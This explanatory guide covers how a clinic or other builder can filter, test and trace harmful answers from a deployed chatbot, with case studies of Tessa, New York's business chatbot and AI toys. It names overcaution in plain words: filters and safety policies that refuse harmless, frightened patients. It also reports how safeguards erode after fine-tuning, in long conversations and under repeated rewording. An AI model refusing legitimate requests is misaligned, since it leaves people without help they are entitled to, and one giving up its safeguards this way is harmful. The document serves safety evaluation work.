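A filter may still be the most effective layer for a builder who can't retrain the model. Many builders use a closed model whose weights they can't change, and a system prompt relies on the same model that is making the mistakes. A filter is a separate program, so fine-tuning the chatbot can't weaken it, and it still checks the answer if a user talks the chatbot out of its instructions. Llama Guard 3 would stop about two thirds of the harmful text that reached it if it did as well on the clinic's conversations as in Hu's test. The builder can also choose the filter's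 threshold, replace it with a better one later, and keep a record of what it stopped.

### Delays, refusals and people in distress

Every check adds time. The input filter has to finish before the model starts, unless the builder runs both at once and discards the answer if the filter flags the message. An output filter that judges the whole answer causes a longer delay, because it has to wait until the model finishes writing. At 30 tokens a second, a 300-token answer takes ten seconds to write, so the patient waits ten seconds plus the time the filter takes, instead of reading the answer as it appears. The software can instead check the answer in pieces as the model writes it, but the patient may then read half of a harmful answer before the filter stops it.

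False alarms affect some patients more than others because filters tend to react to words such as "overdose" and "dangerous". The 500 wrongly flagged conversations will therefore include many from frightened people with urgent and legitimate questions. If the clinic answers every alarm with a refusal, it will turn away eleven harmless patients for each harmful conversation it stops.

A refusal can also be the wrong response when a filter correctly flags a message. A filter should catch a message asking how many tablets it would take to die, but the person who sent it is the one the clinic would least want to cut off. Li, Sun and colleagues report that the four filters they tested reduced some failures but blocked inconsistently and did little to direct people to safe help. They conclude that a generic refusal isn't enough in medicine, where the user often needs safe advice or a referral.

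The clinic can avoid part of this by changing the reply when an alarm goes off instead of ending the conversation. Its fixed reply could begin with the phone numbers of the poison centre and a crisis line, in words that suit both the mother and the person in despair, and then offer a pharmacist. This gives no useful information to someone who means harm. At 545 alarms a month, the pharmacists would have about 18 such conversations a day, and the clinic would have to decide who handles those at night.

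## Testing a chatbot whose answers vary from run to run

Before patients use the chatbot, the clinic needs an estimate of how often it will give them a harmful answer. Asking each dangerous question once gives a poor estimate, because the program draws its answers at random and may answer the same question differently next time. The estimate also depends on how the clinic scores the answers and on how closely the test questions resemble what patients write.

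### One set of prompts, three versions

The clinic should put the same prompts to the model it downloaded, the fine-tuned model, and the complete product with its system prompt, leaflets and filters. A difference between the first two comes from fine-tuning, and a difference between the last two comes from those additions. If the clinic tested only the product, it might not notice that the fine-tuned model has lost most of its refusals and that the product depends entirely on a filter.

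Using the same prompts also makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose the downloaded model answers 4 of 200 harmful requests harmfully and the fine-tuned one answers 12 harmfully. If ten requests newly fail and two newly pass, only those 12 changed results matter to the comparison. If fine-tuning made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as ten to two would occur only about 4% of the time.

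A reasonable first test might look like this:

| Prompts | Number | What the clinic counts |
|---|---|---|
| General harmful requests | 200 | Harmful answers |
| Harmful requests about medicines | 200 | Harmful answers |
| Harmless requests that sound dangerous | 200 | Unnecessary refusals |
| Ordinary patients' questions | 200 | Wrong or unsafe advice |

Collecting five answers to each prompt from each version produces 12,000 answers. A pharmacist who spent a minute on each would need 200 hours, so a judge model has to do most of the first reading.

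Without the third row, a builder can mistake a model that just refuses more requests for a safer one. For instance, when Wu and colleagues put their written safety policy in the prompt, models gave fewer unsafe answers but also refused more harmless requests. Nakao and Takemoto wrote a harmless counterpart for each of their 270 harmful robot instructions, keeping the sentence structure and length as close as they could. They didn't allow simple negation, so "ignore the alarm" couldn't become "do not ignore the alarm". The clinic could pair a request for help getting more sedatives than the doctor prescribed with a request for help asking the doctor to prescribe fewer.

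### How far a score moves by itself

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured how much a safety score changes when nothing important has changed. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and a Mistral model with 7 billion on Dolly and on an equal-sized part of Alpaca. They repeated each training run five times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices, and saved the model after each of five passes through the data. They then gave each saved model the 440 harmful requests in SORRY-Bench.

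Fine-tuning made both models comply with many more of the requests, whatever the seed, but the size of the increase varied. After four passes through Dolly, the Llama model complied with 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another, a difference of about 40 requests. Scores also varied when the researchers tested the same model five times without changing it, usually more for fine-tuned models than for the originals. When asked for a cruel message about Asian students, one fine-tuned model scolded the user on one run and wrote xenophobic abuse on another.

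A higher temperature raised the Llama model's average harmfulness rate but had no visible effect on the Mistral model's. Even for Llama, the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a researcher who used only one seed could have reached the opposite conclusion.

Paramkusham found a far larger spread when fine-tuning Gemma-2 2B on financial data mixed with text meant to preserve its safety. Three random seeds produced models that failed to refuse 2.0%, 15.0% and 69.5% of harmful requests, so a team that had run only the first would have reported that the model's safety was successfully preserved.

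Differences between training seeds matter when a builder compares two methods or plans to retrain with the same one. But the clinic will release one particular adapter, so before release it needs to test many answers from that adapter rather than average results over models it will never use.

Fraser and colleagues recommend changing one thing at a time. In one experiment, they trained the Llama model on its own answers to the Dolly and Alpaca questions, which kept the training procedure but removed the new content. The model lost much less safety than it did when trained on the original answers, so the content of the data, or its format, was the main cause of the loss. They also advise testing at every setting available to users, and repeating runs even if that means testing fewer models.

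The choice of test set can reverse the result. A later study from the same institute, *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026), fine-tuned four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on 1,840 harmful requests from four collections. After training on school mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B was clearly safer than the original on one collection, SORRY-Bench, but less safe on another, BeaverTails-Intent. The two studies also had different results for longer training. Harmfulness rose or stayed level with further passes through the training data in the earlier study, but usually fell after the first two passes in the later one.

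The clinic's simplest remedy for random variation is to ask each question several times. Larsen estimated how many answers are enough by comparing small samples of Llama 3.1 8B's answers with the most common label among all five answers at the same temperature.

| Temperature | Agreement with one answer | Agreement with three answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| 0.3 | 95.1% | 97.4% |
| 0.7 | 92.8% | 96.0% |
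| 1.0 | 90.3% | 94.8% |

Larsen recommends at least three answers per request for a benchmark and ten or more before deployment. But agreement with the most common label measures only typical behaviour. If a model answers a request harmfully one time in twenty, its most common label is "refusal", so a test that never catches the harmful answer the clinic is trying to find still counts as correct.

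### What a clean test can rule out

If a model answers a request harmfully with probability p each time, and the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no harmful answer in n trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a chatbot gives a harmful answer to a request 5% of the time, a tester who sends the request once has a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answer, and one who sends it ten times has a 60% chance. It takes 59 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

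The same formula gives a limit on p after a test with no failures. The highest p that would still produce a clean result at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n log(1 − p) = −3.00. For small p, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 clean trials, the 95% upper limit on p is about 0.3%, so the clinic's 50,000 monthly conversations could include up to 150 harmful answers. One failure in 1,000 trials raises the limit to about 0.47%, or 237 harmful answers a month. To lower the limit to one harmful answer a month, the clinic would need about 150,000 clean trials, three times its monthly traffic.

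These figures are valid only if the test conversations have the same mix as real ones. If all 1,000 were harmful requests, the limit would apply only to the 50 or so conversations of that kind the clinic expects each month. The test would not cover the other 49,950, in which a patient might still get a wrong dose.

The trials must also be independent, and ten answers to each of 100 requests are not 1,000 independent trials. A model that reliably refuses a request will refuse it all ten times, and the last nine refusals add almost nothing. If ρ is the correlation between two answers to the same request, then r requests with m answers each are worth roughly

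n = rm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent trials. With 100 requests, ten answers each and a correlation of 0.5, n is about 182. The limit rises to about 1.65%, or 825 conversations a month. For a fixed number of answers, therefore, more requests lower the limit further than more repetitions do. The clinic still needs some repetition to find requests that fail only occasionally.

### Why patients break these assumptions

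A patient who dislikes an answer can ask again. If each attempt has a 5% chance of a harmful answer, the chance of getting at least one in five attempts is 23%. Larsen looked at the 13% of model-and-request pairs in which at least one of 20 answers fully complied. For half of these pairs, a user would need an average of two attempts or fewer to get such an answer. Patients also reword their questions after a refusal and stop when they get what they wanted, so their attempts are not a random sample.

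Patients' questions also arrive in clusters. If a common blood pressure tablet runs short, hundreds of people may ask in the same week whether they can take half a dose or borrow a relative's pills. A mistake that appeared once in the test could then reach all of them. Spelling errors, other languages and details the testers did not anticipate also change the failure rate, and no formula can correct for a kind of question that is missing from the test.

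A chatbot can also perform worse in tests than in ordinary use. OpenAI says in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that it chose difficult test cases, so its error rates don't represent average traffic. It estimated that 0.05% of messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, too few to study by reading random conversations alone. A clinic needs a difficult test to find faults and a separate sample of ordinary conversations to estimate how often patients encounter them.

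### Long conversations

Most of the tests described so far use a single question and answer, but a worried patient may write 40 messages in one conversation. If each of the 40 replies independently had a 1% chance of being harmful, there would be a 33% chance of at least one harmful reply, even if the model's safety didn't weaken as the conversation went on.

According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), ChatGPT's safeguards can be less reliable in long interactions because parts of the model's safety training may degrade. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT correctly gives a suicide hotline number when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it gives an answer that violates the safeguards. OpenAI gave no failure rate, but it had little reason to admit this weakness in its own product unless it had seen it.

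Two months later, OpenAI estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable on a new set of difficult long conversations. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports further gains in conversations where the risk becomes clear only gradually. Safe responses improved by 50% in cases involving suicide and self-harm, and by 16% in those involving harm to others. These gains must come from a different test, since a rate above 95% can't rise by half. OpenAI doesn't give the rates before and after, so readers can't tell how many failures remained. All these results come from the company's own tests.

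The same article covers risk that spans separate conversations. A user might sound desperate on Monday and ask a neutral question about doses on Thursday. OpenAI responded by having a model write short notes on serious safety concerns and supplying them in later conversations when relevant. A clinic's chatbot lacks this protection if it starts each conversation with no record of earlier ones.

To measure the effect of conversation length, the clinic could ask the same dangerous question at the second, twentieth and sixtieth message of otherwise harmless conversations. Some conversations should include an early hint of despair, because software that drops old messages to save space may remove it from the model's input. Others should include a request that the chatbot answered but should have refused, since a single slip was enough to undo most refusals by Lei and colleagues' staff assistant.

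### Who decides that an answer is harmful

The simplest way to score answers is to search them for refusal phrases. Paramkusham's program looked for 24 phrases, such as "I cannot", in the first 600 characters of each answer. At first it missed refusals written with curly apostrophes, which inflated one model's failure rate from 10.2% to 70.2%. A phrase search can also count an answer as a refusal when it begins "I'm sorry, but" and then gives the instructions anyway.

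A judge model can read the whole answer, but judges disagree. Larsen had Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku label about 35,000 answers as refusals, partial answers or full compliance, and they agreed on 89.1%. This sounds better than it is, because both labelled most answers as refusals and would often have agreed by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (a − c) / (1 − c)

where a is the observed agreement and c the agreement expected by chance. Here c is about 71%, so κ is 0.62. The Llama judge found full compliance in 5.6% of the answers and Claude in 8.3%. Changing the judge therefore raised the apparent failure rate by half.

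A judge can also label identical answers differently. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers at temperature 0 to each of 154 requests, but Claude labelled the answers inconsistently for nine of those requests. Larsen had left Claude at its default temperature, which probably contributed. Inconsistent labelling doesn't explain all the variation, though. When Larsen counted only answers on which both judges agreed, 17.5% of requests still received different labels across runs, down from 26.8%.

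Automated judges can fail badly on unusual text. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to answer multiple-choice science questions with a single letter, and the model then often answered harmful requests with a single letter too. Llama Guard labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe, and the measured harmfulness rate rose from 27.0% to 48.7%. When the researchers applied SafeLoRA, a remedy that restricts how an adapter can change the weights, the rate fell as low as 4.5%. SafeLoRA also made the replies more coherent, so some of the apparent gain in safety probably came from more accurate judging.

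Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always checking the coherence of the answers by measuring their perplexity,

exp( −(1/T) Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) )

where T is the number of tokens in the answer and p comes from a separate language model. High perplexity means that the text is hard to predict, which is a warning to read the answers before trusting the score.

Clinicians can recognise a dangerous dose that a phrase search or a general judge would miss, but they also disagree with each other. In OpenAI's review of more than 1,800 answers about serious mental health situations, psychiatrists and psychologists agreed 71% to 77% of the time, without correcting for chance agreement. Lawyers would probably face a further difficulty, because advice that is right in one country may be wrong in another. In both professions, two experts should score some answers independently and write down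 a rule whenever they disagree.

A practical compromise is to have a judge model read every answer and a pharmacist check all the answers it flags, plus a random sample of the rest. The sample gives an estimate of how many harmful answers the judge misses. If the judge catches 80% of harmful answers and flags none in 1,000 independent trials, the upper limit on p becomes 3/(0.8 × 1,000), or 0.375%, which corresponds to about 188 conversations a month instead of 150.

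### Bad advice that no refusal would prevent

A refusal count treats every answer to a harmful request as equally bad. In Fraser and colleagues' test, a user asked for insults to use against a mother-in-law. The fine-tuned Llama model replied with a harmless sentence about the economy, while the Mistral model listed obscene insults. The scoring program counted both as compliance. After the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, a closed model, it complied with fewer harmful requests, but some of its remaining answers were more toxic than the original model's, including a threat to kill someone for voting.

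A model can refuse less often and also give fewer harmful answers. As Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained their smallest Llama model on Alpaca, it complied with more requests, but Llama Guard classified fewer of its answers as harmful. Models generally complied more often than they gave harmful answers, because some answers were safe without being refusals. The clinic wants this kind of answer when a parent asks about an overdose.

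The most serious problem that a set of harmful requests misses in a medicines chatbot is confident bad advice, such as telling a patient who missed a dose to take two tablets next time. The patient's question is harmless, so the set doesn't include it, and the chatbot should answer it. A chatbot could refuse every request for help with poisoning and still make this mistake every day.

To find such errors, the clinic needs ordinary questions with marking notes. For a question about a missed dose, a pharmacist might write that the chatbot must ask which medicine was missed, must not recommend a double dose, and must say when to call a doctor. A judge model can check answers against these notes much more reliably than it can assess the safety of medical advice without them, though pharmacists should still check some of its marks.

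### Test sets for medicine, law and finance

MedSafetyBench is a public set of harmful medical requests that, according to Nakao and Takemoto, tests whether models comply with the American Medical Association's Principles of Medical Ethics in text conversations. It suits a chatbot better than their own robot test does, but because it is built around breaches of medical ethics, it is unlikely to include a polite question about a missed dose. Other published domain sets, such as CARES and TRIDENT, also need checking against the chatbot's actual work.

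Law and finance have fewer standard tests. To evaluate SPECTRA, Chhabra and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write 2,000 candidate requests for each field, then filtered and labelled them by hand. This left 201 requests in LawSafeEval and 142 in FinSafeEval. With only 142 requests, the upper limit on a chatbot's true failure rate is 2.1% even if it never fails on FinSafeEval, and a measured rate of 7.0% is compatible with true rates from roughly 4% to 12%.

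Model-written test sets can also be weakest in the most harmful categories, because safety training can make the model refuse to write the prompts. GPT-4.1 refused five times to write harmful instructions for three of Nakao and Takemoto's nine categories, including misdiagnosis and tampering with medical devices. The researchers used a smaller version of the model to write these instructions and corrected unnatural wording by hand.

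A public set of requests is still useful for comparing models before choosing one. After that, the clinic should write its own requests with its pharmacists, in its patients' languages, and keep them out of the training data. If it uses a closed model, it should also warn the supplier about the tests. While Fraser and colleagues were running SORRY-Bench, OpenAI flagged their account for political campaigning, and they had to finish some of the tests without ten of the requests.

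### Testing again after every change

A test result applies only to the version the clinic tested. A new adapter, a reworded system prompt, a different temperature, a replacement leaflet or an updated filter can change the answers, and the supplier of a closed model may change the model itself. The clinic should rerun the full test after any change to the model, and at least the medicines part after smaller changes. It should also add every failure that patients or staff report to the test set.

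Between changes, pharmacists could read a random sample of real conversations, with patients' consent and their names removed. If they read 300 a month and find nothing harmful, the upper limit on the share of harmful conversations is 1%, or 500 a month. After ten months with no harmful conversations found, the limit falls to 0.1%, or 50 a month. The monthly samples can be combined only while the chatbot stays the same, so the clinic has to start counting again after a major update.

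## Tracing harmful answers in deployed chatbots to their source

Suppose a patient complains that she missed a blood pressure tablet and the clinic's chatbot told her to take two the next night. The advice could have come from the downloaded model, the pharmacists' training answers, a leaflet, the system prompt or chance in how the model picks its words, and each needs a different fix. To find the cause, the clinic can put the same question to versions of the chatbot with parts removed.

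### Eight versions of the same chatbot

The clinic first needs a record of the whole conversation, the leaflet passages that the search found, the system prompt, the temperature, and the versions of the model and adapter. If it retypes only the patient's last message, it tests the model under different conditions.

Investigators can then switch the system prompt, the retrieved passages and the adapter on or off separately, which gives 2³ = 8 versions. These range from the complete product to the parent model alone, which is the aligned model as the clinic downloaded it. Twenty answers from each version make 160, which a pharmacist can read in under three hours. When a version fails about half the time, two sets of 20 answers can differ by as many as six failures through chance alone, so only larger gaps are informative. Detecting rare failures takes more than 20 answers per version.

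Removing one part at a time would take fewer runs, but it can point to the wrong cause. Suppose an outdated leaflet and several of the pharmacists' answers used to train the adapter both recommend the double dose. The chatbot would still give that advice if the clinic removed only the leaflet or only the adapter, so the clinic might blame the downloaded model. With both removed, the chatbot would give the right answer, showing that the downloaded model was not the source.

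| Versions that often give the bad answer | Likely cause | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| All eight, including the parent model alone | Inherited from the parent model | Whether the right leaflet, pasted in by hand, corrects it |
| Only those with the adapter | Fine-tuning | Whether the training answers contain the advice |
| Only those with retrieved passages | A document, or the model's reading of it | What the passages state |
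| Only those with the system prompt | An instruction | Which sentence, by deleting them one at a time |
| Only those with two particular parts together | A conflict between the parts | How the wording of one affects the other |
| None | A rare random draw, or a change since the complaint | More runs, and the version records |

If the adapter is responsible and the pharmacists' answers contain the double dose, the domain data are wrong, and the clinic should correct them and retrain. If the pharmacists' answers contain nothing like it, fine-tuning has probably made the model more likely to produce something it had already learned. In that case the advice is inherited, even though the parent model rarely gives it without the adapter.

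Retrieval can fail in three ways that look alike to the patient: the leaflet is wrong, the search found the wrong leaflet, or the model misread the right one. Checking the saved passages usually reveals which one happened. A failed search is easy to mistake for an inherited fault, because the model falls back on its general knowledge and all eight versions give the same bad advice. This is why the table lists pasting in the right leaflet by hand as a suggested step.

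A model can also make a false claim that was not in its training text. These errors tend to vary between runs, so one answer might recommend two tablets, another half a tablet and a third waiting until the weekend. A misconception from the training text is more likely to recur in similar words, but this is only a rule of thumb, since models can repeat the other kind of error too. Where the developer has published the training data, as with Olmo 3, the clinic can search it for the claim.

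A missing filter explains why the patient received a harmful answer, but not why the model wrote it. The clinic should therefore run the saved answer through its output filter as a separate test, although the filter will probably let through a wrong dose if the wording is polite.

In the public cases that follow, outsiders could test only the finished product. The evidence for what caused the harmful answers comes from the operators' statements and from comparisons that journalists and consumer groups made.

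### Tessa, the eating disorder chatbot

The chatbot Tessa ran on behalf of the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a clinical psychologist, helped lead the team that built it with NEDA funding. The version they tested could give only a limited number of prewritten responses, according to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023). Fitzsimmons-Craft said the team chose this design because AI wasn't ready for these patients. Cass, a company that operated Tessa as a free service, upgraded its systems in 2022 and added a question-and-answer feature that generates new text.

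In late May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who once had an eating disorder, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. It offered resources for healthy eating habits and, when she asked for details, gave her targets for weekly weight loss and daily calories. She sent screenshots to NEDA, which disabled the chatbot less than 24 hours later.

The charity and the company disagree about whether the charity knew of the upgrade. Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, told the station that the change was part of NEDA's contract. NEDA's chief executive said that nobody had told the charity about it and that she would not have approved it. In a statement to Cheddar, NEDA said the arrangement left "zero opportunity for generative programming".

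The public evidence suggests that the added feature was the cause. The psychologists had not written the dieting advice, and Cass had since added a feature to Tessa that could generate its own answers. But neither side has named the model behind the feature or described the data Cass gave it, so the advice could have come from internet text or from the company's own material. Dieting tips of this sort are so common online that the model more likely inherited the advice from internet text, but this is a guess.

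Jordan News' *A wellness chatbot is offline after its ‘harmful’ on weight loss* reports that Rauws also said Tessa had many guardrails, kept to specific topics and told users to consult a professional. These safeguards could all have worked as designed and still let the advice through, because eating is on topic for an eating disorder chatbot and the same advice would be unremarkable if given to most other people who asked.

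In an earlier complaint, in October 2022, the head of another eating disorder charity sent NEDA screenshots in which Tessa urged her to choose fruit over "unhealthy" snacks. Rauws says this text was prewritten and did not involve generative AI, while Fitzsimmons-Craft denies that her team wrote it. Prewritten text can evidently be harmful too, but it can be found and deleted, and this text was gone soon after the complaint. A generated answer cannot be removed this way because it is not stored as a sentence in a script.

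### New York City's business chatbot

New York City launched a chatbot in October 2023 to help business owners follow its rules. The city built it on Microsoft's cloud platform, and it was supposed to draw on more than 2,000 city web pages for businesses, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024). The Markup's original investigation, *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (March 2024), found that the chatbot told employers they could take their workers' tips and landlords they could turn away tenants because of their source of income. The chatbot also got the minimum wage wrong and said that shops could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids.

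The city left the chatbot online but added a warning not to treat its responses as legal advice, improved some answers and apparently narrowed the range of questions it would take (The Markup, *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot*, 2026). A year later, the city widened that range to city services in general, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation’s MyCity System*. In a 2025 summary of the audit, the Comptroller reported that the chatbot still didn't consistently provide accurate information, and criticised the oversight and testing of the wider project. The city's technology office disagreed with every recommendation and made no changes. A new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" in January 2026, and it was offline by 4 February.

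There is no sign that anyone supplied the chatbot with harmful material, and an abuse filter would have flagged nothing. Inherited knowledge could explain some of the answers. Shops in much of the United States may refuse cash, so a general model will have been trained on many pages that say so, and it would repeat them if the search failed to supply the New York rule. That explanation doesn't fit the advice about tips, because federal law forbids employers to keep them. In that case, the model may have misinterpreted a page or made some other error.

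The passages that the search program supplied for each question would largely settle the cause, but they aren't public, so it remains unknown. If the city's page on cash payments was in the model's input, the model misread it, and the city needed a better model or clearer pages. If the page wasn't there, the city needed a better search. The warning label didn't improve the model, the pages or the search.

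### Kumma, the teddy bear

*Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), a November 2025 report by the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, describes tests of AI toys. The group bought four toys, but one could not stay online long enough to be tested. Kumma, a bear made by the Singapore company FoloToy, ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, and its owner could select other models through a web page.

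| Toy | Underlying model | Dangerous household objects | Mature subjects in conversations of 10 minutes to an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumma | GPT-4o by default | Said where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags | Discussed many sexually explicit topics and introduced some itself |
| Curio's Grok | Not stated; OpenAI and Perplexity AI may receive users' data | Said where to find plastic bags | Kept to clear limits |
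| Miko 3 | Not stated | Said where to find plastic bags and matches | Remembered a few prompts at most, so long conversations weren't possible |

The testers set the user's age to five on the other two toys, but Kumma had no such setting. They also noted that Kumma's answers to the same question varied. In short exchanges about sex, drugs or violence, it tended to give a little information and then change the subject. It produced the explicit material in longer exchanges, which fits OpenAI's admission that its safeguards can weaken as a conversation gets longer.

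Murray and colleagues also ran Kumma on a model from the French company Mistral, and it explained step by step how to light a match. Changing the model but not the toy partly tests where the fault lies. Kumma gave unsuitable information with models from two developers, which makes a fault peculiar to GPT-4o less likely and suggests that the toy lacked effective guardrails. The comparison is rough because the testers didn't report putting the same questions to both models. Curio's toy kept to its limits and may also have used an OpenAI model. If that were confirmed, it would also suggest that Kumma lacked effective guardrails.

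Much of what Kumma said would have been acceptable from a chatbot for adults, so the best-supported explanation is that too little was added to the general model to adapt it to children. Researchers can't tell how much FoloToy's instructions contributed, and how much GPT-4o's behaviour in long conversations did, without seeing the system prompt and running the same conversations on GPT-4o alone.

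FoloToy suspended sales of all its products and announced a safety audit. OpenAI suspended the company for breaking its policies, a spokesperson told Veltman (2025) in *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn*. FoloToy's Kumma teddy bear was back on sale before the end of the month. The company said on its website that the bear now used a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by China's ByteDance, according to Malay Mail's *Singapore‑based FoloToy’s ‘Kumma’ AI teddy bear back on sale* (2025). But Futurism found two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 among the choices on the bear's customer page.

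*Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* (Landymore) reports that when PIRG later asked OpenAI about this, OpenAI said FoloToy's access was still revoked. A parent who bought the bear after the audit had no reliable way to know which model it used, and so couldn't tell whether PIRG's results still applied. PIRG did say that FoloToy had changed the toy after the audit (Combs, 2025).

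### AI toys in January 2026

Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that studies children and technology, tested several more AI toys, including Miko 3 and Bondu. Every toy had guardrails around sensitive topics, but the testers judged 27% of the toys' outputs unsuitable for children, including some that involved self-harm. Klein (2026) reports in *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* that the group advised parents to keep such toys from children under five and to use "extreme caution" up to age 13.

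The toys had guardrails, so a complete lack of safeguards can't explain the harmful answers, but the public evidence doesn't show what does. Nobody has established which models the toys use, or published the makers' instructions or any fine-tuning data. The 27% figure also depends on what the testers asked and how strictly they judged the answers. PIRG had found Miko 3 fairly cautious only two months earlier.

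An audit of finished products can show that they fail without showing why. It can't show whether a specialised product is safer than the general model inside it unless the auditors put the same questions to both. The *SAFE-Teen* evaluation came closer to tracing the cause of failures, because it ran chatbots with and without a system prompt for teenagers. Two of them still failed often with the prompt, so a lack of instructions doesn't fully explain their failures.

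### Who can repair which cause

The company that trained the general model can change what it learned. The builder can change nearly everything else.

| Cause | What the model's developer can do | What the builder can do |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited content or tendency | Change the training and release a new version | Choose another model, or add instructions, documents and filters |
| Refusals weakened by fine-tuning | Make safety training sturdier | Repair, retrain or remove the adapter |
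| Wrong domain data | Little | Correct the data and train again |
| Wrong or missing document | Nothing | Correct or add it, often the same day |
| Missing filter | Offer one with the model | Switch it on and choose the threshold |
| Plain error | Improve the model | Quote the leaflet directly, or pass the question to a person |

A builder's repairs work around an inherited fault without removing it from the model, but they are often enough. New York could have corrected its chatbot's answer about cash by making sure the model received the right page, whatever it had learned elsewhere.

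OpenAI told PIRG that its policies require companies using its models to "keep minors safe", and that it gives them some tools for detecting harmful content and monitors activity for violations. Murray and colleagues could not establish whether companies have to use the tools. Landymore reports that when PIRG later signed up as a developer with OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, none asked a substantive question about the planned product, and that only Anthropic asked whether it was for minors. PIRG then built a simulated teddy bear on three of the platforms, in under 15 minutes each.

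It is reasonable to expect a toymaker to adapt a model for children, since only the toymaker knows for certain who will use it. But a supplier that never asks who the users will be can't offer a safer version or warn that its model is unsuitable, and it may first learn about the toy from a consumer group.

Tessa also involved a charity, NEDA, which put its name to the chatbot while Cass ran it. By NEDA's account, it didn't know that the software could generate text. A charity in that position can't trace or fix harmful answers, but it can insist on a contract that requires notice of every change and a chance to test the new version before the public uses it.

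### What a builder can't see in a closed model

A builder who uses a closed model can still remove the system prompt and the retrieved documents. If the supplier hosted the fine-tuning, the builder can usually also ask the original model the same question. But this tests the supplier's whole service, which may add instructions before the builder's or filter the answer afterwards, so a refusal could come from a filter that the builder doesn't know about.

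A builder using a closed model also has no access to the base model or the training data. If the parent model recommends a double dose, a clinic can't find out whether the advice came from a web page, came from the examples used to train the assistant, or has no specific source. The source hardly matters for an immediate repair, because the clinic would give the chatbot the correct leaflet in each case. It matters more for a tendency that appears across many subjects, such as agreeing with patients who want to stop their medicine, because no single document will correct it.

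A more practical problem is that the supplier may update or retire a model without notice before the complaint arrives. A clean result in the eight-version test would then show only that the new model doesn't make the old one's mistake. A builder can reduce this risk by choosing a dated version where the supplier offers one, keeping the full record of each conversation for as long as privacy rules allow, and sending the same few dozen questions every week to see whether the answers change. The clinic in the example has an easier task because it downloaded its model, so it can keep the files and rerun the patient's question on exactly the same weights years later.
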